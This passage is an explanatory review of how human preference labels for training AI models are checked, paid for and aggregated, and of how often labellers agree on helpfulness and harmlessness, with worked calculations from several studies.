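Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two preference datasets was systematically biased in particular directions rather than purely random. When they removed the most inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Adding votes from similar labellers would not remove a bias they all share.

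### How an employer can detect guessing

An employer sees the label but not the effort behind it. Two labellers may disagree because of a legitimate difference of opinion, so disagreement doesn't prove carelessness. The employer also can't judge one person's work from the finished assistant, because developers train it on many people's labels, often mixed with AI-generated data. The employer therefore has to infer the commitment rate from a sample.

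Gold questions are one way to do this. In what Liu, Wang and colleagues call expert-based monitoring, an expert labels some of the same pairs and the employer counts the matches. Their alternative, self-consistency monitoring, shows the labeller some pairs twice. A guesser repeats the earlier choice half the time, while a careful person usually repeats it. If careful labellers would change their answer on a share δ/2 of repeated pairs, the expected consistency is

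1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Some of these checks reveal much more per item than others. The table shows how many items an employer would need to tell a consistently careful labeller from one who guesses on 30% of pairs, with about a 5% chance of misjudging either. The pass rates for careful labellers are illustrative.

| Check | Fully committed labeller passes | 70% committed labeller passes | Items needed |
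|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions that a careful person gets right 98% of the time | 98% | 84% | About 35 |
| Repeated pairs on which a careful person is consistent 95% of the time | 95% | 82% | About 55 |
| Comparison with an expert, when careful labeller and expert are each right 90% of the time | 82% | 72% | About 200 |
| Comparison with an expert on pairs that split careful people 60 to 40 | 52% | 51% | About 75,000 |

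When people split almost evenly on a pair, comparing a labeller with an expert is almost useless, because two careful people agree barely more often than two guessers. Liu, Wang and colleagues used existing preference models to estimate how people would split on pairs from four datasets, and found mostly near-even splits in a safety dataset from Peking University. For that dataset and two others, an employer would need 100 to 500 checks per labeller to bring the errors down to a reasonable level, even with an ideal test based on the true splits. If a labeller produces 1,000 labels a week, the employer might as well have experts do the labelling as have them check hundreds of those labels.

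Repeating pairs avoids differences of taste by comparing each labeller with themselves. This test did better than the ideal expert check over a wide range of sample sizes, and its advantage was greatest on the safety dataset. However, that comparison assumes how often careful people change their minds, and they may do so more often on close pairs. The test also catches only random guessing, so it misses a labeller who always picks the longer response without reading either one, because those choices are perfectly consistent.

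Gold questions need less work per labeller but more preparation. In a follow-up paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that good gold questions have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the task. They suggest taking as candidates the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched people's choices for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

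They then tested the idea with 90 labellers on Prolific. Some gold questions were ordinary pairs with clear answers, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, the researchers compared how accurately labellers who got every gold question right and labellers who missed at least one judged the remaining pairs. The gap was larger when the gold questions were ordinary pairs. This supports using disguised questions to find careless labellers, though very easy pairs test attention more than judgement.

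Some products collect preferences from anonymous users, for whom gold questions are impractical. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing these users responses from two models, one known to be stronger, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the stronger model's responses.

### Bonuses and sliding scales

Detecting careless labels affects labellers' effort only if their pay depends on the results. Economists model this as a principal-agent problem, in which an employer sets the terms and a worker then chooses how hard to work. In the version by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the employer announces how pay will depend on checks of the labels. The labeller then weighs expected pay against effort and chooses a commitment rate, and the employer checks n items and pays accordingly.

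A flat piece rate, however high, gives this labeller no reason to take care, because guessing is easier and pays the same. The model leaves out pride in the work and the fear of losing a well-paid job, so field experiments are needed to show whether a plain raise improves real labels. It also assumes a fixed number of labels, so it does not cover the temptation to rush to earn more.

The simplest way to reward care is a bonus for passing a threshold. Suppose an employer repeats 50 pairs and pays $10 if at least 40 of the answers match. With the consistency assumed in the table, a fully committed labeller is almost certain to get the bonus. The chance is still over 99% at 90% commitment, but it falls to 92% at 80% commitment and 69% at 70%. Dropping from full commitment to 90% costs the labeller about 6 cents on average, while dropping from 80% to 70% costs about $2.30. A labeller who knows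 this will ease off until the risk of missing the bonus outweighs the effort saved.

More checks make the pass rate more precise, but they also let the labeller work closer to the threshold. The employer therefore has to adjust the threshold and bonus as the number of checks grows. Even then, some labellers who did what the employer wanted will miss the bonus by bad luck. The model assumes people dislike this risk, so the employer has to pay them extra to accept it.

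A sliding scale, which economists call a linear contract, pays in proportion to the share of checks passed, so every bit of care earns something and there is no threshold to aim for. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the bonus and the sliding scale with an ideal in which the employer can see effort directly. They prove that, with n checks, the employer's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best bonus and 1/n under a sliding scale. No contract can improve on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its earlier size under a bonus and to 25% under a sliding scale.

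These results show how fast the loss shrinks as checks accumulate, but not how large it is in dollars. To design the contract, the employer must also know how much the labeller dislikes effort and risk, which real employers can only estimate.

The weaker the check, the more steeply pay must rise with the pass rate. Suppose that, at the level of care the employer wants, one more percentage point of commitment takes effort that the labeller values at 10 cents. With the repeated pairs in the table, that extra point raises the expected pass rate by 0.45 points, so the employer must pay about 22 cents for each point of the pass rate. With an expert check on pairs that split people 60 to 40, it raises the expected pass rate by only 0.02 points, so the employer must pay $5 for each point. In a sample of 100, one unlucky mismatch would then cost the labeller $5. Most people would probably find such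 pay intolerable, although a sliding scale could reach the ideal with a single check if labellers cared only about average pay.

### Paying labellers for agreeing with each other

Peer prediction does without gold answers by comparing labellers with one another. Simply paying for agreement would invite everyone to pick the first response every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, therefore subtract the agreement that two people would reach without looking at the items:

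score = agreement on the same item − agreement expected from their answers to different items

The score subtracts the agreement rate on unrelated pairs from the rate on shared pairs, much as kappa subtracts chance agreement. Suppose the right answer is equally often the first or the second response. Two careful labellers with 90% accuracy then agree on 82% of shared pairs and would match on 50% of unrelated ones, so their average score is 0.32. If one of them judges only 70% of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, that labeller's average score falls to about 0.22. If both always pick the first response, they agree on 100% of both shared and unrelated pairs and score zero.

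Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extend the method to questions with more than two answers. Their scheme rewards any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance would predict. For example, "slightly better" from one labeller and "much better" from another might count as a match on a scale of preference strength. They prove that no strategy earns more on average than honest reporting when others are honest too, and that answering without looking at the item earns strictly less.

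The guarantee assumes that labellers have nothing else to coordinate on. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out that people can often observe something irrelevant with little effort, such as an essay's length. If all labellers choose the longer response, their answers vary from pair to pair and match perfectly, so they may earn more than careful labellers. Gao and colleagues prove that no general scheme based only on the labellers' reports can rule this out.

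The experimental evidence is mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an early test in which Mechanical Turk workers soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid better. People given no incentive to be truthful answered more truthfully. The test was a game that showed the possible earnings and required no effort to find the truth, so it resembled labelling only loosely. Shnayder and colleagues cite another study in which such coordination did not seem to be a problem.

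Labellers can now produce matching answers even more easily by copying a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer also ask a model for labels, then compare people only across items to which the model gave the same answer. Agreement that comes from copying the model then earns little, while agreement from human judgement is still rewarded. In tests on two subjective labelling datasets with simulated cheats, this method was the most robust of those compared. It works when people copy or guess on some items and answer honestly on others. It may fail if they combine their own judgement with the model's answer in more elaborate ways, or use a model whose errors differ from those of the employer's model.

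The form of payment can also undermine peer prediction. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that most guarantees that honesty is the best strategy concern the average score and assume that each extra point is worth the same to the labeller. That assumption fails if the employer pays a bonus only for scores above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues offer a scheme for two-way choices in which honesty remains best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

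Employers who can afford some trusted checks may not need peer prediction. Gao and colleagues analyse a simpler plan in which the employer checks a random share of answers against a trusted evaluator's, pays for agreement on those answers, and pays a flat amount for the rest. Under a condition that held for every applicable scheme they knew of, this plan gave stronger guarantees with fewer trusted checks than a mixture of checks and peer prediction.

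### Estimating each labeller's reliability

Employers can also leave pay unchanged and give better labellers more influence over the final label. A majority vote ignores differences in skill. If one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 79% of the time, so the employer would do better using only the best labeller's answers.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published what is now the standard method for finding out which labellers are reliable. It gives each labeller a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. The matrix can show, for instance, that someone catches nearly all unsafe responses but also flags many safe ones. As Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) explain in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, the method takes the majority vote as a provisional answer and estimates each labeller's error rates against it. It then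 recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to reliable labellers, and repeats the cycle until the estimates settle.

It may seem odd that reliability can emerge without any known answers. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) uses a related method for two-way choices that makes the logic visible. The labeller with 90% accuracy agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, while the two weaker labellers agree with each other on 52%. With chance agreement at 50%, the kappas are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For the best labeller,

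√(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8

A kappa of 0.8 with the right answers corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, which is correct.

The calculation assumes that labellers make their errors independently once the right answer is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model. If the two weaker labellers both copied the same 60% accurate model, they would agree on every item. The same formula would then put their accuracy at 100% and the best labeller's at 58%.

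The method also needs several labels per item. Khetan and colleagues note that projects rarely collect more than three to five, too few for the method to improve much on a majority vote. With one label per item, the provisional answer is whatever the labeller said, so every labeller appears perfect. Training methods that weight labellers can avoid this problem by comparing each person's labels with a model's predictions.

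### More pairs, more votes or higher pay

A fixed budget forces a choice between labelling more items, collecting more labels per item, and paying more per label. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) sets out the first two options with a budget of 12,000 labels, which can cover 12,000 items once or 4,000 items three times. If the employer instead pays twice as much per label, the same money buys 6,000 labels.

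One rough way to compare the plans is to convert each plan's labels into an equivalent number of error-free ones. If labels have accuracy q, random errors shrink the measured difference to 2q − 1 times its true size. Precision grows only with the square root of the number of labels, so for averages over many similar pairs, n such labels are about as informative as n(2q − 1)² error-free ones.

| Plan for the same budget | Pairs | Accuracy of final label | Worth in error-free labels |
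|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 12,000 | 75.5% | 3,120 |
| Majority of three | 4,000 | 85% | 1,950 |
| Two labels, and a third only if they differ | 5,060 | 85% | 2,470 |
| Double pay, which raises accuracy to 80% | 6,000 | 80% | 2,160 |
| Double pay, which raises accuracy to 90% | 6,000 | 90% | 3,840 |

By this measure, doubling the price is worthwhile only if accuracy rises from 75.5% to at least 86%. If careful judgements are right 90% of the time, that would require commitment to rise from 64% to 90%. A raise could not achieve this for labellers who were already careful but found the pairs difficult.

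By this yardstick, it is better to label more pairs once than fewer pairs repeatedly. Khetan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for image classification when labellers are good enough and new images cost almost nothing. Repeated labelling can be better when labels are very noisy. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and replaced some labels with random wrong ones. Repeated labels became more valuable as the noise increased, and at very high noise the network learned nothing without them. But the task had ten possible answers, so wrong votes rarely matched. Voting helps less when there are only two responses to choose from.

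The best mix of cheap and careful labels also depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares weak labels priced at 10 cents with good ones priced at $1. In one of its experiments, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, buying only good ones worked best above $1,024, and a mixture worked best in between. The weak labels came from a small language model and the prices were arbitrary, so these thresholds don't apply directly to crowdworkers and experts. The same pattern is plausible for human labels, since cheap labels stop helping once a model has learned what it can from them.

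Employers do not have to treat every pair or labeller alike. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the problem as jointly choosing which comparison to ask about next and whom to ask. An employer might give difficult medical pairs to a psychiatrist and easy refusals to crowdworkers. Any plan needs some pairs judged by more than one labeller, because measuring agreement, peer prediction and the Dawid-Skene method all require it.

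### When a pair has no right answer

Accuracy has no clear meaning if careful people legitimately prefer different responses. If 60% of them prefer a cautious refusal and 40% prefer a partial answer, a large panel's majority vote would almost always choose the refusal. A reward model trained on these majority labels would learn a near-unanimous preference that people do not have. The Dawid-Skene method would treat the minority as unreliable. If some labellers took the minority side on most pairs, it could count their choices as evidence for the other response.

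Payment schemes would penalise the same people. A gold question with a disputed answer rewards labellers who share the employer's opinion. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme assumes that each question has a hidden right answer, which careful labellers find more often than not. Under that scheme, someone who consistently disagrees with the majority could earn less than someone who guesses. Such a labeller would earn more by predicting the popular answer than by giving their honest one.

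Showing people the same pairs again can still separate carelessness from a real division of opinion, provided that people's own views are stable. Suppose people would split 80 to 20 if they were careful, but everyone guesses on 30% of pairs. The labels will split 71 to 29, and the reward model's score gap will be about 0.9 instead of 1.4. Careful people who really were divided 71 to 29 would produce the same split, but they would mostly repeat their choices when they saw the pairs again.

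## How often labellers agree on helpfulness and harmlessness

Published rates of agreement between people who judged the same responses range from about half to nearly nine in ten. The studies differ in how similar the two responses were, whether labellers could declare a tie, and what question they answered, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the labellers were more careful or better informed.

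### From 63% to 88%

The best-known figure is the 63% average agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers in 2022, on about 320 pairs. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with OpenAI's work on summaries and on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. They suspected the sample was unusually hard, because their reward models predicted crowdworkers' choices several percentage points less accurately on it than on the full test set. Even a typical sample of that size has a margin of error of about five points. They did not report separate figures for helpfulness and harmlessness.

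*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement. Three PhD students with research interests in computer science each compared 300 pairs of Chinese responses, choosing one response or a tie. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs. Jin and colleagues contrast this with the 60% to 75% they describe as common in earlier work, including Anthropic's.

But the students probably had an easier job than Anthropic's crowdworkers. Jin and colleagues collected responses to each prompt from 65 language models, the largest about 470 times the size of the smallest. They sorted the responses into five clusters and kept one from each, always including GPT-4's. A pair could therefore contain one response from one of the strongest models of the time and one from a very weak model. The prompts covered university subjects, so many of the weaker responses probably contained mistakes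 that a PhD student could spot. The crowdworkers mostly compared responses from models of the same size, on whatever topic they had chosen to discuss. The students also judged overall preference, so their agreement is weak evidence of how often labellers agree on harmlessness.

The highest agreement figures come from a Peking University safety dataset. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels of crowdworkers, quality inspectors, project managers and researchers. Agreement ranged from 83.8% between crowdworkers and researchers to 88.2% between project managers and researchers. The paper does not specify whether these figures describe the dataset's safety labels, harm categories or preferences.

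Two features of the project would have raised agreement on any of them. Labellers saw GPT-4's suggested label and its reasoning before they decided, so their judgements were not independent. Ji and colleagues added these suggestions because even well-trained people had labelled inconsistently in an earlier project. Labellers could also withdraw an item if the choice was highly subjective, needed specialist knowledge or involved two nearly identical responses. If, for example, people agreed on 85% of ordinary items but only 55% of items like these, and such items made up a fifth of the data, withdrawing them would raise overall agreement from 79% to 85%.

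The project also sent back batches that failed inspection. GPT-4 checked a fifth of the labels in each batch, and at least 80% had to pass. Human inspectors then checked a tenth and required 85% to pass. If the published figures describe accepted batches, agreement of about 85% partly reflects the acceptance threshold.

Suggestions from a language model can make people look more consistent than they are, because models agree with one another more than people do. Six language models judged the same sample as Jin and colleagues' students, and any two of the models agreed on 90% to 96% of the pairs.

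### Close pairs and easy pairs

The Bradley–Terry formula shows roughly how much agreement between labellers depends on the gap between two responses. It converts the gap in their reward model scores into the share of labellers, P, who would choose the higher-scoring response. Two labellers drawn at random then agree with probability P² + (1 − P)², which is 50% with no gap, 61% with a gap of 1, 79% with a gap of 2, and 91% with a gap of 3. The same people, working with the same care, could therefore produce a figure like Anthropic's on one set of pairs and one like Jin and colleagues' on another.

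The formula fits Anthropic's data fairly well. Bai and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by the gap between their scores. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring response about as often as the formula predicted. When the scores came from a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring response slightly more often than predicted.

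Real datasets mix obvious pairs with close ones, and the overall agreement rate depends on the share of each. If labellers agree on 95% of obvious pairs and 55% of close ones, a dataset with 20% obvious pairs has 63% agreement, and one with 60% obvious pairs has 79%. A project can therefore raise its agreement rate by including more pairs in which one response is plainly bad, but a reward model learns little more from many such pairs than from a few.

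Agreement may also fall as assistants improve, even if the labellers stay the same. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted people's choices less accurately when both responses had high scores. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart and tend to have similar scores, and that their data contained few pairs of good responses to learn from. The first two reasons apply to people as well. A developer who sees agreement drop between rounds of collection should therefore check whether the responses have become more alike before blaming the labellers.

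Researchers can also make a dataset look easier after people have labelled it. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 postgraduate computer science students judge 720 of Anthropic's response pairs, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. Two students judged each pair after an hour of training. They chose the better response, or neither, and marked whether it was a little or much better, which gives a five-point scale from −2 (first response much better) to +2 (second response much better).

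On 13% of the pairs, the two students were three or four points apart. For example, one might have found the first response much better while the other found the second a little better. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.43 for all the pairs and 0.72 without this 13%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the filtered data are of high quality.

That conclusion overstates the students' agreement, because removing the widest disagreements raises kappa for any group of labellers. If two people guessed independently, using each of the five points about as often as the students did, their weighted kappa would be 0 before the same filtering and almost 0.5 after it. The unfiltered 0.43 is the better guide to how well the students agreed.

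### What happens to ties

The students' choices also show how much the treatment of ties matters. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of the pairs and chose opposite responses on 19%. On the other 22%, one student chose a response and the other chose neither. Since "neither" made up a fifth of all answers, both students must have chosen it on about 9% of the pairs. We can use these shares to calculate agreement under other rules for ties.

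| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third answer, and matches only another tie | 59% | 36% | 0.36 |
| A tie counts as agreement with any answer | 81% | 68% | 0.40 |
| Pairs that either student called a tie are left out | 72% | 50% | 0.45 |
| A coin toss replaces every tie | 66% | 50% | 0.31 |

The same labels give raw agreement from 59% to 81%, depending on how ties are treated. The highest raw agreement does not come with the highest kappa, because counting a tie as agreement with any choice also raises the agreement expected by chance. The kappas in the table are unweighted. Dsouza and Kovatchev report a kappa of 0.40 for these choices, weighted so that two opposite choices count as a larger disagreement than a choice and a tie.

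The coin-toss row is the closest to Anthropic's format, which forced workers to choose a side. Labellers who had to choose would probably agree a little more often than if a coin toss settled their ties, since many people who call a tie lean slightly one way. Anthropic also excluded the weakest preferences, which should have removed some near-ties. Even so, the students' 66% is close to Anthropic's 63%, although different people judged different samples of the pairs. Differences in the pairs and in the rules for counting ties could explain much of the gap between 63% and the higher figures in later work.

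Leaving out ties raises agreement by removing the pairs on which at least one person saw little difference. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs may overestimate how clear people's preferences are. Forcing a choice keeps the close pairs but adds nearly random labels, which balance out only when there are many of them.

### Rating one response or comparing two

Developers usually collect comparisons because they expect comparisons to be easier and more consistent than scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by having the same students also rate each response separately from 1 to 5. The students did the two tasks at different times, with the items in a different order.

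Students did not clearly agree more when comparing responses than when rating them. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the graded comparisons, but these figures come from different scales and different numbers of items. A fairer test turns each student's two ratings into a choice by treating the higher-rated response as preferred. Kappa for these indirect choices was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for the direct ones.

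Raw agreement differed a little more, because the ratings left more pairs on which only one of the two students saw a difference. Which format had higher agreement depended on how ties were counted. When a tie counted as a separate answer, agreement was 54% for choices based on ratings and 59% for direct choices. When a tie counted as agreement with any answer, it was 86% for ratings and 81% for direct choices.

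However, students' ratings and direct choices did not always match. They favoured the same response on 60% of pairs. On 12%, the student gave the higher rating to the response they rejected in the direct comparison. Someone rating a response alone may judge it against their idea of a good answer, while seeing a second response can draw attention to a particular difference, such as an extra warning.

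Dsouza and Kovatchev also argue that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. They found that the most contested items in the two formats overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But chance alone would produce an overlap of 0.11 or a little more, and two students per pair are too few to tell a contested item from one that a single student misread. A close pair could easily get two matching labels in one format and two opposite ones in the other. The result shows that disagreement between two people is a poor way to find difficult items, but not that the items are equally difficult.

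The students' instructions probably lowered agreement in both formats. The researchers asked about "quality" without defining it, to encourage a range of views. The training examples covered helpfulness, harmlessness and invented facts, so with no set definition, two students could reasonably judge the same pair by different criteria. The study reports one agreement figure for both halves of the data, so it cannot show which criterion people agree on more.

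### Whether harmlessness gets more agreement

The most useful comparison of the two criteria comes from *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026). They took 700 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 700 from its harmlessness data, and asked 32 professionals from an in-house annotation team which response was more helpful or more harmless. Each task had 21 labellers, including 10 who did both, and three labellers judged each conversation. They could choose either response or "neutral", which the interface presented as an equally valid answer.

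He et al. report how often labellers differed from the majority, rather than how often two labellers agreed, because they wanted to simulate individual labellers with a language model. Each conversation had three labellers, and 20.2% of harmlessness labels and 23.3% of helpfulness labels differed from the majority. These figures exclude conversations on which all three labellers gave different answers.

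The rate at which two labellers agreed can be calculated from how often labels departed from the majority. When a conversation has a majority, at most one of its three labels can differ, so the 20.2% departure rate for harmlessness means that about 61% of the conversations had one dissenter and 39% were unanimous. All three pairs of labellers agree in a unanimous conversation, but only one pair agrees when there is a dissenter. Two labellers therefore agreed on about 60% of harmlessness items, and the same calculation gives 53% for helpfulness. The true figures must be lower, because the calculation excludes conversations without a majority, where no two labellers agreed. If one conversation in ten had three different answers, agreement would be 54% on harmlessness and 48% on helpfulness.

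Labellers in this study seem to have agreed slightly more on harmlessness than on helpfulness. Part of the difference comes from chance matches on ties, since they chose "neutral" on 44% of harmlessness judgements and 31% of helpfulness ones. This effect is small, because chance alone would produce 35% agreement on harmlessness and 33% on helpfulness. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would be at most 0.38 for harmlessness and 0.30 for helpfulness, so a gap remains.

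But the two sets of conversations were different, and the harmlessness set may have contained more pairs that nobody could rank, such as two polite refusals. The labellers also differed in how readily they called a tie. Among the 10 people who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" on one tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). Replacing a few labellers could therefore change agreement on either criterion.

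A smaller study appears to support the opposite conclusion. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained models to give more useful answers to sensitive questions, and used people to check an AI judge's verdicts. Three Mechanical Turk workers compared the old and new responses to each of 50 prompts, marking which was more helpful and which was more harmless, with ties allowed. Workers needed at least 5,000 previously approved tasks to take part, and earned $12 an hour.

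For helpfulness, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more labellers, was 0.48. If the workers used the three answers about equally, raw agreement was about 65%. With only 50 prompts, the margin of error on the kappa is about 0.15 either way. Manoranjan and colleagues also report that all three workers gave different answers on just one prompt. This is only slightly reassuring, because three people guessing at random would all give different answers only 22% of the time.

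The researchers give no kappa for harmlessness, but they mark results with a kappa above 0.4 and the harmlessness result is unmarked, so its kappa was presumably 0.4 or lower. The workers may still have agreed at least as often on harmlessness as on helpfulness. The AI judge rated the old and new responses as equally harmless in more than 90% of comparisons, and if the workers also saw mostly ties, they could agree often and still have a low kappa. For example, if 80% of their answers were ties and the rest were evenly divided, chance agreement would be 66%. Raw agreement of 79%, which is higher than for helpfulness, would then give a kappa of only 0.38.

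The table sets out the records, with raw and chance-corrected agreement in separate columns. A blank means that the source gives no figure.

| Study | Items | Labellers | Question | Ties | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | About 320 pairs | Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | Both criteria, reported together | Not in the source data | 63% | |
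| Ji and colleagues | | Crowdworkers, inspectors, managers and researchers | Not specified | | 83.8–88.2% | |
| Jin and colleagues | 300 pairs | 3 PhD students | Overall preference | Allowed | 77–80% | |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 720 pairs | 33 postgraduates, two per pair | Quality, undefined | Allowed | 59% | 0.40 (weighted kappa) |
| He and colleagues | 700 pairs | 21 professionals, three per pair | More helpful | Allowed | At most 53% (calculated) | At most 0.30 (calculated) |
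| He and colleagues | 700 pairs | 21 professionals, three per pair | More harmless | Allowed | At most 60% (calculated) | At most 0.38 (calculated) |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | 50 pairs | Mechanical Turk workers, three per pair | More helpful | Allowed | | 0.48 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | 50 pairs | Mechanical Turk workers, three per pair | More harmless | Allowed | | Probably 0.4 or lower |

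The stronger evidence comes from He and colleagues, who used labellers from one team and 14 times as many pairs per criterion. Their results suggest that people comparing Anthropic's pairs agree on harmlessness at least as much as on helpfulness. The difference is small, though, and might reverse in a set of conversations with fewer pairs in which both responses are refusals.

### Safe or unsafe, and which is safer

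Many safety projects ask whether a single response is safe, which is a simpler question about harm. People can agree on the answer and still disagree about which of two responses is safer. Two published examples from Ji and colleagues' dataset show why.

In one example, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The first is labelled unsafe and the second safe, so the ranking follows from the labels. In another example, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database, and both responses recommend deceptive emails and other forms of attack. Both are labelled unsafe, with the same harm categories and the highest level of severity. The labellers still had to rank them, because the guidelines required a choice unless the content was highly similar. Two people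 could easily agree that both responses are unsafe but disagree about which is less harmful.

The same difficulty arises when both responses are safe. A labeller might favour the shorter refusal because it reveals nothing, or the longer one because it directs the user to help. This may be one reason He and colleagues' labellers so often chose "neutral" for harmlessness. Agreement on rankings therefore depends on how many pairs contain one safe and one unsafe response, and agreement on safety labels depends on how many responses are borderline.

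A single safety label can also hide disagreement about why a response is unsafe. Ji and colleagues' labellers checked each response against 19 categories of harm and counted it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. If one labeller marks a response unsafe because it violates privacy and another because it assists an economic crime, their safety labels still match. The researchers report that their labellers varied in how they assigned the categories, some of which overlap.

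Ji and colleagues do not publish human agreement for each kind of label, but the performance of a classifier trained on the data gives a rough idea. It matched the safe-or-unsafe label 93% of the time, the severity level 85% of the time, and the exact set of categories 71% of the time. Finer labels are harder to predict partly because there are more ways to be wrong, so the drop from 93% to 71% overstates any difference in human agreement. Ji and colleagues nevertheless attribute some of the weak results to annotator biases and overlap between categories. Labellers could therefore agree on "unsafe" 85% of the time but agree much less often on what the harm was. A developer who wants to treat privacy violations differently from violence would need to measure agreement on the type of harm separately.

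## Why labellers disagree, and whether they agree with themselves

An agreement rate shows how often two labellers chose differently but not why. The reason matters when deciding how to spend money on labels, because better pay might stop a labeller from skimming but won't change what that person thinks an assistant should refuse. Employers can show the same person an item twice to catch guessing, and this also helps to distinguish skimming from a real difference of opinion.

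### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreements happen because a labeller misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. Others come from unclear criteria, which two careful people can read differently. A labeller may also have no settled view and make up a judgement on the spot. Two people may also understand the question the same way but answer differently because they hold different values.

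Several of these sources of disagreement appear in DICES, a safety dataset. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe response. Each person answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last response, and a "yes" to any kind of harm counted as rating it unsafe.

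Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used these labels to work out what each person seemed to count as unsafe. They fitted simple rules for each person and compared those rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels. Some people had apparently misunderstood the task and marked a response unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts accepted such replies, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them.

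Groups also differed. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennials as a group called this unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear rules and different values often overlap, since someone who clarifies a rule about changing the subject must decide what the chatbot owes the user. Their analysis also appears to include all 123 people, although Aroyo and colleagues had excluded 19 of them for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Some of the unusual rules may therefore describe people who weren't paying attention.

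The table shows how each source would probably respond to pay, time and training. These are expectations based on the nature of each problem, not measured effects.

| Source | Same answer on a repeat? | Could pay or time help? | Could training or instructions help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Often not | Yes, if the labeller is careless or rushed | Yes, through practice and shorter tasks |
| Unclear criterion | Usually | Very little | Yes, through clearer wording and examples |
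| Judgement made up on the spot | Often not | Time to think might help, but pay alone probably wouldn't | Partly, for example by asking about each quality separately |
| Different values | Usually | No | Only by asking labellers to apply someone else's standard |

A labeller who misunderstands the whole task is an exception in the first row. They make the same mistake every time, so a repeat test would not detect it, but a practice round with feedback could correct it.

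Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend practice rounds and short sessions to reduce errors, but warn against defining vague concepts too rigidly. They cite a project that sorted television programmes by type of violence. Its detailed rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Training can make labellers agree on a definition that few other people would accept.

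Labellers may also consider things the criteria leave out. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) collected 5,372 comments from people judging the safety of AI-generated images. Some found images harmful because of distorted faces or poor image quality, which the usual safety categories don't cover.

With only a few labels per item, it is hard to tell why labellers disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which analyses hate-speech labels, notes that a 2–1 split might come from one person misreading the post or from a real difference in what people count as hate speech. If each of three labellers misjudges 10% of clear items, 27% of those items will have a 2–1 split. With the 104 people left in DICES, the same error rate would produce about 10 dissenters per item and almost never 40, so a large, even split there needs an explanation other than occasional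 mistakes.

### What people split over in preference data

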